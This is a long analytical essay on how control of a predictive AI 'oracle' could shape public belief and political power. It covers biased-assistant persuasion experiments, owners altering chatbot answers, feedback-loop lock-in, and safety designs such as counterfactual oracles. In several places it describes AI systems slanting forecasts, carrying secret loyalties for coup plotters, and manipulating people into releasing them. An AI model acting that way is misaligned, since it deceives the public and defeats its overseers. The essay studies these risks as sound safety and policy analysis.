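In another task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services and asked the assistant for feedback on their plan. Democrats who consulted the conservative assistant cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

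Participants who noticed the bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI changed theirs slightly less. Both findings are only correlations, since the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice a bias or know about AI. They measured opinions right after the conversations and then told everyone about the deception, so the experiment can't show how long the changes lasted.

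An assistant can influence people even when they haven't asked it anything. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which opinions again moved towards the bias of an autocomplete tool. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, told the magazine that few people realise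 this is happening.

### Do people believe AI forecasts?

Few experiments have given people AI forecasts and measured what they believed afterwards. Spiro found no statistically significant shift in human forecasts towards those of the models, but the study was unlikely to detect a shift even if there was one.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, come closer. They asked 991 people to forecast six future events with help from an AI assistant. They instructed one group's assistant to follow the methods of superforecasters, and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

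Both of the stronger assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding one unusual question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41%, and the one designed to forecast badly improved it by 29%. People may have ignored the bad assistant's worst advice, or its forecasts may still have contained useful facts.

This is mildly reassuring about incompetence but less so about manipulation, because the bad assistant's errors served no one's purpose, whereas a controller would push particular forecasts in a chosen direction. A controller could also give accurate help on five questions out of six and manipulate the sixth, and the group's overall accuracy might still improve.

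*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people revise a judgement after getting a recommendation in words from an AI whose workings they can't see. It warns that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength, though Bayes' rule would require them to. Participants never learned whether the AI was right. The paper leaves for later work the two questions that matter most for a public oracle with a track record: whether people would respond differently to a calibrated probability, and whether feedback would teach them how reliable the AI is.

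Research on forecasts in general has found that households revise their inflation expectations by about a percentage point when they read official figures or forecasts. When bank customers read expert forecasts of inflation and exchange rates, their expectations changed, but their spending didn't change in the way standard theory predicts. American investors responded less to a stock-market forecast when they read that an AI had made it. These findings suggest that a controller would have to earn a good deal of trust before its forecasts had much influence, and that even then people might believe a forecast without acting on it.

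### Owners who changed the answers

The company that supplies an AI system can influence opinion even if everyone has equal access to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could do this by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Companies also change their models' answers for ordinary commercial reasons. In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this, and a user would have struggled to notice the change without comparing thousands of conversations.

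Some changes have been openly political. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on the social network X, including replies to questions about baseball. Users noticed within hours because the remarks were out of place. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person, but it promised closer monitoring and began publishing the instructions.

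That July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok produced posts praising Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output over insults to the country's president. xAI apologised and blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok copy the tone of extremist posts by users. Days later, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and changed the instructions again. A model may therefore lean towards its owner's views even without instructions to do so.

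In China, the state limits what AI models can say. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. A 2024 technical standard tells companies to make sure their models refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer, so a model can't comply by avoiding politics altogether. Foreign users quickly encountered these limits when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, asked R1 1,360 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, and R1 refused or gave an official line on about 85% of them. R1's trained parameters were public, so the American company Perplexity was able to retrain it to answer such questions and release the result within weeks.

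In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order doesn't dictate what companies tell the public, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two. Supporters think the order corrects slants that companies had introduced, while critics think it imposes the government's own.

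These cases show that owners and governments are willing to shape answers, and that an owner can do it by editing a few lines of instructions, much as Fisher and colleagues did in their experiment. None of the cases involved a controller slanting a probability. They probably came to light because the changes were public or crude. Moving one forecast from 50% to 55% would not produce an offensive post for users to share, so we can learn little from the known cases about how often owners make smaller changes.

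### Would slanted beliefs resist correction?

Indoctrinated beliefs resist later contrary evidence, and the persuasion experiments don't test for this. A participant whose opinion is still two points higher after ten months may abandon that change on hearing a good objection, and one whose opinion returned to its original level in a week may just have forgotten the conversation.

Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test because people often hold them despite strong evidence against them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted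 for at least two months. Many still believed the theory afterwards, but the result suggests that evidence can weaken such beliefs.

This finding suggests that an independent AI could help people whom a slanted oracle had misled. But Costello and colleagues found in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. And if the oracle's controller has a monopoly, nobody else may be able to offer an AI that argues against the oracle's forecasts.

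An AI that changes people's opinions may also be informing them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes checking this by comparing the effect of talking to a language model with the results of deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced material on a policy and discuss it before giving their opinion. The 4,088 American participants changed their views by an average of roughly one point in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10. Across 65 policy questions, the average change was associated with the change in the earlier polls. If an owner slanted a model on one of those questions, the model's effect should move away from the poll's. This check wouldn't work for questions that no deliberative poll had covered.

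None of these experiments directly tests premise 5. A direct test would give people slanted forecasts for several months, then show them outcomes or an honest rival forecast and measure whether they changed their minds as much as the evidence warranted. The Argentine households who corrected for false inflation figures are an encouraging precedent, but they had rival figures to compare them with.

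### When models and users learn from each other

A belief might become entrenched without any owner intending it if an AI learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, because small effects in each direction could build up. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, and using the AI made their own judgements more biased.

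Chatbots also shift their answers towards their users' opinions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) measured how both the users' and the chatbot's opinions changed during a conversation. Participants sensed that the chatbot was moving towards their view but greatly underestimated how much. Someone who mistakes this shift for independent agreement will become more confident without good reason.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models that mistake mathematically. A group of users tries to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and sends the result to everyone. The users treat it as fresh evidence, although it partly consists of what they said earlier. They count their own evidence twice, tell the AI they are now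 more confident, and then count the same evidence again.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. With N − 1 users, old evidence comes back after a round trip multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The group locks in to a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.2. The product is 100 × 0.04 = 4, so confidence based on the first observations quadruples with each round trip and is about a thousand times too high after five. New observations arrive at a steady rate and never outweigh the early ones, so random errors in the early ones stay in the estimate permanently. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the echo dies away and the group eventually finds the truth.

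The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a "false" belief is any belief that isn't exactly right. With 100 honest users, the average of the first round of observations would typically be off by only a tenth of one user's usual error. The group could therefore get stuck on an estimate that was close to the truth, with far too much confidence in it. An owner could make the error much worse by giving the AI a slanted estimate at the start, because the loop would amplify the slant along with the honest evidence. Users might then go on defending the slant after the owner had stopped adding to it, as premise 5 requires.

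The model assumes that users never talk to one another and never realise that the AI has learned from them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that an AI doesn't get from people, would work against lock-in. They also note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. An oracle that trains on actual outcomes has further protection because it keeps getting evidence from outside the loop, though it would have less of this protection on long-range questions.

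The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing people with different opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted another copy, which they took for an expert although it was only summarising their own views. On all four topics, nearly all the copies ended up close to one extreme. The simulation shows how these models behave when told to trust an authority. Real people would have other sources, and some would refuse to listen.

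Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in real life using WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the models were learning from users and narrowing users' ideas, variety should decline over time, and faster after each update. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after all three updates they could study.

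They then followed the most active 1% of users, in case different people had started using the site. All six of their measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and their main one narrowly missed (p = 0.07). They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Variety in what people write to a chatbot is also an indirect measure of what they believe, since someone who asks only about taxes for a month may be using it for their tax return without having changed any opinions.

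## What control of prediction would do to politics

Whoever controlled the predictor could gain a good deal of political power before anyone's beliefs became entrenched. They could keep forecasts secret and act on them first, publish them and become the source everyone consults, or publish most of them honestly and withhold or slant a few. These uses partly conflict, because publishing a forecast builds trust but gives up the head start.

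### A currency crisis that only the government foresees

Suppose a central bank has promised to sell dollars at ten crowns each. The public thinks there is a 10% chance that it will have to break this promise within three months. The government's oracle, which is much better informed, puts the chance at 80% and predicts that a dollar would then cost 14 crowns.

If the government keeps this forecast secret, a minister with 10 million crowns can buy $1 million. After the crisis those dollars would be worth 14 million crowns, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 4 million, or 3.2 million crowns. Other savers pay for this gain, because if the central bank has $20 billion in reserves and people would want to exchange crowns worth $60 billion, every dollar an insider buys at the old price is one that somebody else can't buy. The governing party could also call an election before the crisis to avoid facing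 angry voters after it.

Acting on a secret forecast tends to reveal part of it, however. Suppose governments call early elections 60% of the time when a crisis is coming and 20% of the time otherwise. People who had put the chance of a crisis at 10% should raise it to 25% when they hear of an early election. If a government acted on its oracle's secret forecasts for years, traders would learn to watch what it did.

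A forecast of a protest wave is easier to exploit quietly. The government could raise pensions a month beforehand, or detain likely organisers for a few days. Guriev and Treisman (2019) report in *Informational Autocrats* that the authorities in Russia and Morocco already use short preventive detentions to disrupt opposition events. If no protest follows, outsiders can't tell whether there would have been one.

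Publishing the 80% forecast would instead make savers rush to buy dollars. The reserves would run out, and the crisis would probably arrive within days. The oracle would look impressive, but the government would have lost its head start and might be blamed for the panic. The government would benefit later, because people who have seen the oracle correctly predict floods, harvests and one currency crisis are more likely to believe its forecast that a new tax will create jobs.

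The controller can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and publication by trading on a forecast before publishing it. For example, it could buy dollars on Monday and publish the forecast on Friday. The forecast would still count towards the oracle's track record because it was published before the event.

Selective use could be even more powerful. Suppose the government wants to cut pensions, and the oracle has forecast the chance of a crisis under each of three policies.

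| Policy | Oracle's forecast of a crisis | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 80% |
| Cut pensions | 25% | 25% |
| Tax property | 25% | Nothing |

A parliament that sees only the published forecasts will probably cut pensions, and the property tax will then never be tested. Both published forecasts are genuine, so an audit of them would find nothing wrong. Someone outside the government would have to be able to ask the predictor about the property tax to find out what was missing.

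The government could also lie outright. Six weeks before an election, it might publish a 15% chance of a crisis instead of 80%. If the crisis came, that would not expose the lie, because events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen. The crisis would favour an honest rival's forecast of 80% over the government's by more than five to one, but the public could make that comparison only if a rival existed.

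### Could an oracle help someone seize power?

Some controllers might go beyond swaying a vote on pensions and try to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could help a small group take over a country. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. They also warn that a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, and that a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

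An oracle can't replace soldiers or officials, because it can't drive a tank or collect taxes. Its controller still needs people to carry out any plan, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. This dependence on people is the best political argument for limiting powerful AI systems to answering questions.

The warning about exclusive access applies almost fully, because a coup depends heavily on predicting how other people will behave. Suppose the plotters need five commanders to join them. If each commander has a 50% chance of agreeing, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is about 3%. If an oracle could identify five who each had a 95% chance of agreeing, that chance would rise to about 77%. The plotters could also ask which judges would object and how to delay them, much as the first group with a superintelligent oracle could ask about its competitors.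 The public would not have to trust the oracle or even know that it exists.

A trusted public oracle could help plotters in another way. Soldiers who want to be on the winning side, like depositors deciding whether to join a bank run, act on what they expect others to do. If the oracle gave a 90% chance that the president would be out of office by Friday, enough soldiers might change sides to make the prediction come true.

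A secret loyalty in an oracle would be a tendency to slant its answers in favour of someone other than its apparent controller. For example, an engineer might train it to tell parliament's security committee that the chance of a coup was only 2% whenever the engineer's friends were planning one. The agency that ran the oracle might sincerely promise never to slant an answer but be unable to keep that promise. Random audits would be unlikely to catch such rare false answers.

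### Rulers who manage information

A ruler can also use information to stay in office without a coup. Guriev and Treisman argue that many modern autocrats survive by persuading the public that they govern competently. These "informational autocrats" hold elections and allow some opposition, but buy off or quietly censor the people who could expose them. The boundary with flawed democracy is blurred, and Guriev and Treisman's borderline cases include Argentina under Cristina Kirchner, whose government fined economists for publishing independent inflation figures.

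Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who first came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year fell from 59% for leaders who started in the 1970s to 16% for those who started in the 2000s. Human rights groups now report abuses more thoroughly, so the true decline may be larger. The share of non-democracies with an official ideology also fell, from 42% in 1983 to around 20% in the 1990s and 2000s.

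The researchers then counted words in speeches to the general public by 18 leaders.

| Type of leader | Words about violence | Words about the economy | Words about public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt dictators, such as Stalin and Franco | 1.41% | 0.99% | 0.12% |
| Informational autocrats, such as Putin and Chávez | 0.51% | 2.28% | 0.58% |
| Democrats, such as Roosevelt and Obama | 0.65% | 1.87% | 0.32% |

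The informational autocrats sounded much more like democrats than like overt dictators. The sample is small, though, and depended partly on which speeches were available.

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a state in which the public can't observe directly whether the ruler is competent, but a small informed elite can. Citizens have to judge the ruler from their living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they revolt. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, bribes or police, but then has less to spend on living standards. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, which presents an earlier version of the model, finds that an incompetent ruler's reputation can grow while living standards fall.

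A trusted oracle could supply a ruler with excuses for bad years. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that their ruler is competent, and that bad years happen 20% of the time under competent rulers and 60% of the time under incompetent ones. After a bad year, they should lower their estimate from 50% to 25%. But if the oracle had announced in January that world conditions made a bad year equally likely whoever was in charge, people who believed it would stay at 50%. Politicians often blame bad luck afterwards, but a forecast published in advance is much more convincing.

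Guriev and Treisman tested two predictions of their theory using the Gallup World Poll, which surveyed about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries from 2006 to 2017. They treated people who had completed higher education as the informed elite. Educated people and the general public agreed about how free the press was where it was free, but the public was less aware of censorship where it existed, by up to almost eight percentage points. Educated people were less likely than others to approve of their leaders in authoritarian states and flawed democracies, but more likely to in established democracies.

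Those results fit the theory but don't prove it. Educated people may dislike autocrats because of their values rather than because they know more, although the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for income. People in authoritarian states may also hide their opinions from pollsters. Guriev and Treisman's figures show that autocrats have changed their methods and that the public in censored countries tends to overestimate its press freedom. The figures can't show how much of any ruler's survival is due to managing information, and none of the data concern forecasts.

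If the theory is right, a ruler needs less than premise 5 requires. In the theory, citizens believe "rationally but incorrectly" that the ruler is competent. They aren't indoctrinated, and would change their minds if they learned the truth. The ruler only has to keep them from learning it for as long as he wants to stay in office.

The theory also suggests that an oracle could strengthen or weaken such a ruler. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, paid million-dollar bribes to television stations to slant their coverage. If everyone relied on one oracle, a ruler would need to control only the oracle. But Guriev and Treisman expect manipulation to fail once the informed elite is too large to silence. If every citizen could ask an honest oracle whether the government had caused a recession, the informed elite would include nearly everybody.

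### Objections that don't depend on a lie

The argument in five premises concerns slanted answers. Some philosophers would object to rule by a predictor even if it never gave one.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best what treatment a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

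He answers that political authority needs a justification that every "qualified" point of view can accept. Qualified views exclude those such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others, but they include some mistaken views. Even if the Pope had access to God's will, a government could not justify coercing atheists on Catholic grounds. Likewise, people can reasonably doubt that a proposed group of experts is as wise as it claims.

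Estlund thinks democratic procedures must have some tendency to reach good decisions. Fairness alone doesn't justify democracy, in his view, because tossing a coin would also be fair. He compares democratic procedures to a jury trial, whose verdict people should respect even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. A more accurate procedure might not have more authority.

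An oracle with a long public record is a hard case for this view because its expertise is much harder to doubt than a priest's or a professor's. Someone who rejects its rain forecasts after ten thousand successes may be unreasonable. But its record is little evidence that it can answer long-range questions or that its controller will stay honest, so people can still reasonably doubt it where the political stakes are highest. A forecast also doesn't settle what people ought to want. The oracle may predict that a new airport would create 5,000 jobs and wake 40,000 people every morning, and people who accept both numbers can still disagree about whether to build it.

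*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critical review, replies that Estlund's argument doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a form based on the claim that ignorance can disqualify people from power over others, which is weaker than the claim that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* says that, in his view, uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. This policy would become dangerous if a government used the oracle's answers to decide who counted as informed, because whoever controlled the oracle could then disqualify people who disagreed with them.

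The political theorist Hélène Landemore questions whether a few experts would make better decisions. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that the quality of democratic decisions depends more on the variety of ways people think than on how able each person is. *The Argument for Democracy* builds on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page to develop this into a "Number Trumps Ability" theorem. Under the right conditions, open discussion brings in information that a small group would miss, and majority voting then combines people's judgements.

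A related result of Page's shows how an oracle could interfere with this. For any set of numerical forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

When people all rely on the same oracle, their individual forecasts can improve on average while the group's average forecast gets worse. Suppose three people forecast economic growth of 1%, 3% and 5%, and it turns out to be 4%. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, an average of 3.67. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 2.67, gives the squared error of their average forecast, which is 1. Now suppose all three copy an oracle's forecast of 2.5%. Each has a squared error of 2.25, below the earlier average of 3.67, but the variance is now zero, so the squared error of their average forecast rises from 1 to 2.25.

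This harm disappears if the oracle is accurate enough. If it had predicted 3.5%, the group's squared error would have been 0.25. So the argument from diversity is weak when the oracle clearly outperforms everyone else's combined judgement, at least on questions people have already thought to ask. The argument is stronger when it comes to choosing which questions to ask, because a farmer whose well has dried up may raise one that would never occur to the oracle's controller.

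The mathematical case for democracy is also open to dispute. Landemore herself calls it "a fairly bold claim" in *Democratic Reason*. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the assumptions of one of Hong and Page's theorems can't hold for a choice between two options, such as the yes-or-no votes assemblies often take. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) questions how far results about small problem-solving groups apply to whole democracies.

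The philosopher Philip Pettit raises a different kind of objection in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that people are free only if they aren't subject to someone else's arbitrary will. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any time. Pettit counts deception and control of the agenda as forms of interference, so his argument applies to a controller who could change a forecast or leave out the property tax. A public with no other source of forecasts would be at the controller's mercy even if it had never abused its position. Oberman made a similar point about people who can't resist an assistant's advice.

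Pettit's complaint is about power that the people affected by it can't check. Everyone depends on people who might mislead them, such as mechanics and newspaper editors, but a customer can go to another garage, and a court can punish fraud. The complaint gets weaker as people gain ways to contest the oracle's answers or to stop relying on it. Unlike Landemore's argument, it doesn't get weaker as the oracle becomes more accurate.

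### What a shared oracle could do for politics

A trusted common source would also have large benefits, and anyone who wants to restrict oracles should consider what would be lost. Politicians often disagree about what a policy would do as well as about what they want. If two parties accepted the same forecast of how many jobs a minimum wage would destroy, they could focus on whether higher pay was worth the lost jobs. Researchers haven't yet shown that AI systems are good at such conditional forecasts, so this benefit remains hypothetical.

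An honest oracle would also make it harder for governments to excuse bad policies. If it had put the chance of a recession at 10% under the old budget and 60% under the new one, a finance minister who had adopted the new one would struggle to blame world markets when the recession came. Governments might abandon some bad policies just because the forecasts were public.

Perhaps the greatest benefit would be fewer wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly for both sides and they could agree in advance on a settlement both would prefer. In his example, two states dispute something worth $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If both think they have a 50% chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

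Suppose instead that each side is 80% confident of winning. War then seems worth $60 to each, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, a peaceful settlement exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%. If both accepted an oracle's forecast that one side had a 70% chance of winning, that side would settle for anything above $50 and the other for anything above $10, which leaves $40 to bargain over.

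Rational states with the same information should make the same forecast, so sharing what they know could prevent such wars. Fearon argues that they often don't share it because they gain by bluffing or hiding their strength. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely ignored this, having already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". They might have believed an oracle with no stake in the dispute, but if Russia had owned it, they would have had as much reason to ignore it as to ignore the minister.

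The oracle would also need information that governments try to keep secret, and some governments would feed it false data. Publishing the forecast would sometimes change the military situation, since a surprise attack no longer works once the target knows about it.

Who has the oracle matters even when it prevents a war. In a version of Fearon's bargaining model, two states dispute $100, and the first makes a demand that the second must accept or fight. Both agree that each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and that war would cost the first state $20. The first state doesn't know whether war would cost the second $10 or $40. The second state would fight if left with less than $40 in the first case, or less than $10 in the second.

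The first state can safely offer $40 and keep $60. It can also offer $10, which leaves it with $90 if the second state accepts but only $30 if the second state fights. If the first state thinks there is a 60% chance that the second will accept, the smaller offer is worth an average of 0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $30 = $66. That is more than the $60 from the safe offer, so the first state accepts a 40% chance of war. An oracle that revealed the second state's costs of war would remove that risk.

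Now suppose the first state thinks there is only a 40% chance that the second will give in. The risky offer is then worth $54 on average, so the first state makes the safe offer of $40. If it alone gets an oracle and learns that war would cost the second state $40, it will offer $10 instead. There is still no war, but the second state loses $30 because the first state's uncertainty no longer protects it. Exclusive access to an oracle could therefore produce a peace in which one country takes nearly everything.

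Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't always trust each other to keep an agreement. A declining power may attack now because it fears what a rising power will demand in ten years, whatever that power promises today. Forecasts wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because an oracle that gave the rising power a 95% chance of future dominance would confirm the declining power's fears. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this mistrust contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligent AI. A state about to gain exclusive control of a powerful oracle could provoke the same fear.

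Some dangers might justify giving one actor a decisive lead. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest that if technology could make it cheap and easy to destroy humanity, preventing this might involve favouring a path on which some actor becomes powerful enough to stabilise the world, for instance by controlling the technology centrally. This argument for the power to prevent humanity's destruction gives little support to letting one controller decide what voters hear about unemployment.

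### Who may ask, and who sees the answers

An accurate oracle could help a government cheat its savers or help those savers hold the government to account. Much depends on who can question it and who sees its answers.

| Who may ask? | Who sees the answers? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the controller | Only the controller | Insiders buy dollars before everyone else |
| Only the controller | Everyone | Savers learn of the crisis, but nobody hears about the property tax |
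| Anyone | Only the person who asked | The opposition can ask about the property tax, and plotters can ask about commanders |
| Anyone | Everyone | Nobody gets a head start, but one frightening answer can start a run |

Letting the opposition question the predictor would be the most effective way to prevent selective withholding, because the opposition could find out what the government had left out. Publishing answers immediately would be the most effective way to keep insiders from acting on them first. Neither measure would stop a controller from slanting the answers, so people could still vote on false forecasts unless the country also had some way to check them.

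Letting everyone ask the predictor anything would also harm people. Users could ask how their neighbours would vote, which witnesses would give way under threats, or which bank was most likely to fail next. Almost everyone would want to forbid some of these questions, but whoever wrote the list of forbidden questions could also include some that were merely embarrassing, such as what would happen if the country taxed property.

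## Designs and rules that limit the controller

A list of forbidden questions restrains a controller only if someone else writes the list. Researchers have proposed many other safeguards for oracles, but the most technical ones change the oracle's incentives and do much less to restrain its controller.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst: an oracle so capable that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" has no reason to give that answer, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. A round works like this:

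1. Someone asks about a quantity that people can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides what happens to it.
3. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, the draw hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and pays the oracle accordingly.

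The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the true value, o is the answer, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read earns nothing, however they react to it, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. A hidden answer can't change the outcome, so the scoring rule rewards honesty as it should. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

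In the bank example, where forecasts of 5% and 99% would both come true, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would choose 99%. If depositors stay calm when no forecast is published, a counterfactual oracle would answer 5%, and that forecast would still be right if published.

Other answers become inaccurate once people read them. In the traffic example, a forecast of 60% would be accurate, but a counterfactual oracle will answer 90%, the chance of a jam if drivers hear no forecast. Many drivers will then stay at home, and the real chance will be 45%.

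Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company made 70% of what it would have made without one, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. But a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

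The design also restricts what people can ask. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment in the rounds when the answer is hidden. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question in those rounds, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If a rival had already started a run by publishing 99%, a counterfactual oracle would correctly answer 99% too. The design is therefore hard to combine with competition, which is one of the main protections against a monopoly.

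This weakens premise 2, that forecasts move what people do, only for the oracle, which no longer picks a forecast for its effects. The controller still reads the answer first and can change 5% to 99% before publishing it. The controller may also run the scoring system, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume nobody can manipulate. If Argentina's government had rewarded an oracle according to the official inflation figures, the oracle would have learned to forecast inflation about ten points too low.

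### Answers from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can only give answers that people have already judged safe to read. They might list five companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle picks one, people act on the answer, and at the end of the week the oracle receives

(m − r) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it picked. The best of the five earns 1, the second-best 0.75 and the worst 0. The oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over a series of harmless-looking answers.

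Two oracles could do the same. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to five bits (32 possible answers) is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe only if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

People read every answer from this kind of oracle, so it can earn its reward by giving an answer that comes true because they act on it. If it predicts that a company's shares will rise, for example, investors might buy them and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not the oracle gave one.

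They also suggest a way to judge advice that can't otherwise be tested. If the oracle recommends a research project, people can fund both that project and one picked at random, then compare the two. A government could do this with its bridge contractors. If it sometimes hired the contractor with the worse forecast, it would find out whether the controller had slanted that forecast, though a bridge would occasionally be late. This weakens premise 3, that the public can't tell slanted answers from honest ones.

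A fixed list may also weaken premise 5 slightly, since an oracle that can't supply arguments has less to persuade people with. But the controller can write the arguments and may also write the list. A government that allows only "change nothing" and "cut pensions" has ruled out the property tax before the oracle begins. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that people could reward the oracle by personal judgement, because a sufficiently intelligent one would work out what they wanted. A controller could train an oracle this way to serve a private interest without writing that interest down.

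### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for a safe oracle is "Scientist AI", from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want it to speed up research, block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and help people build more capable AI safely.

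The proposal includes two protections against forecasts that change events. The system could predict events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, much like a counterfactual oracle. A second copy could check each answer and withhold any that would influence the world in unethical ways, for instance by affecting an election. Withholding election forecasts would weaken premise 2 where a few votes matter most. But someone has to decide which influences are unethical, and a controller who could still read the withheld forecasts would be the only one with access to them.

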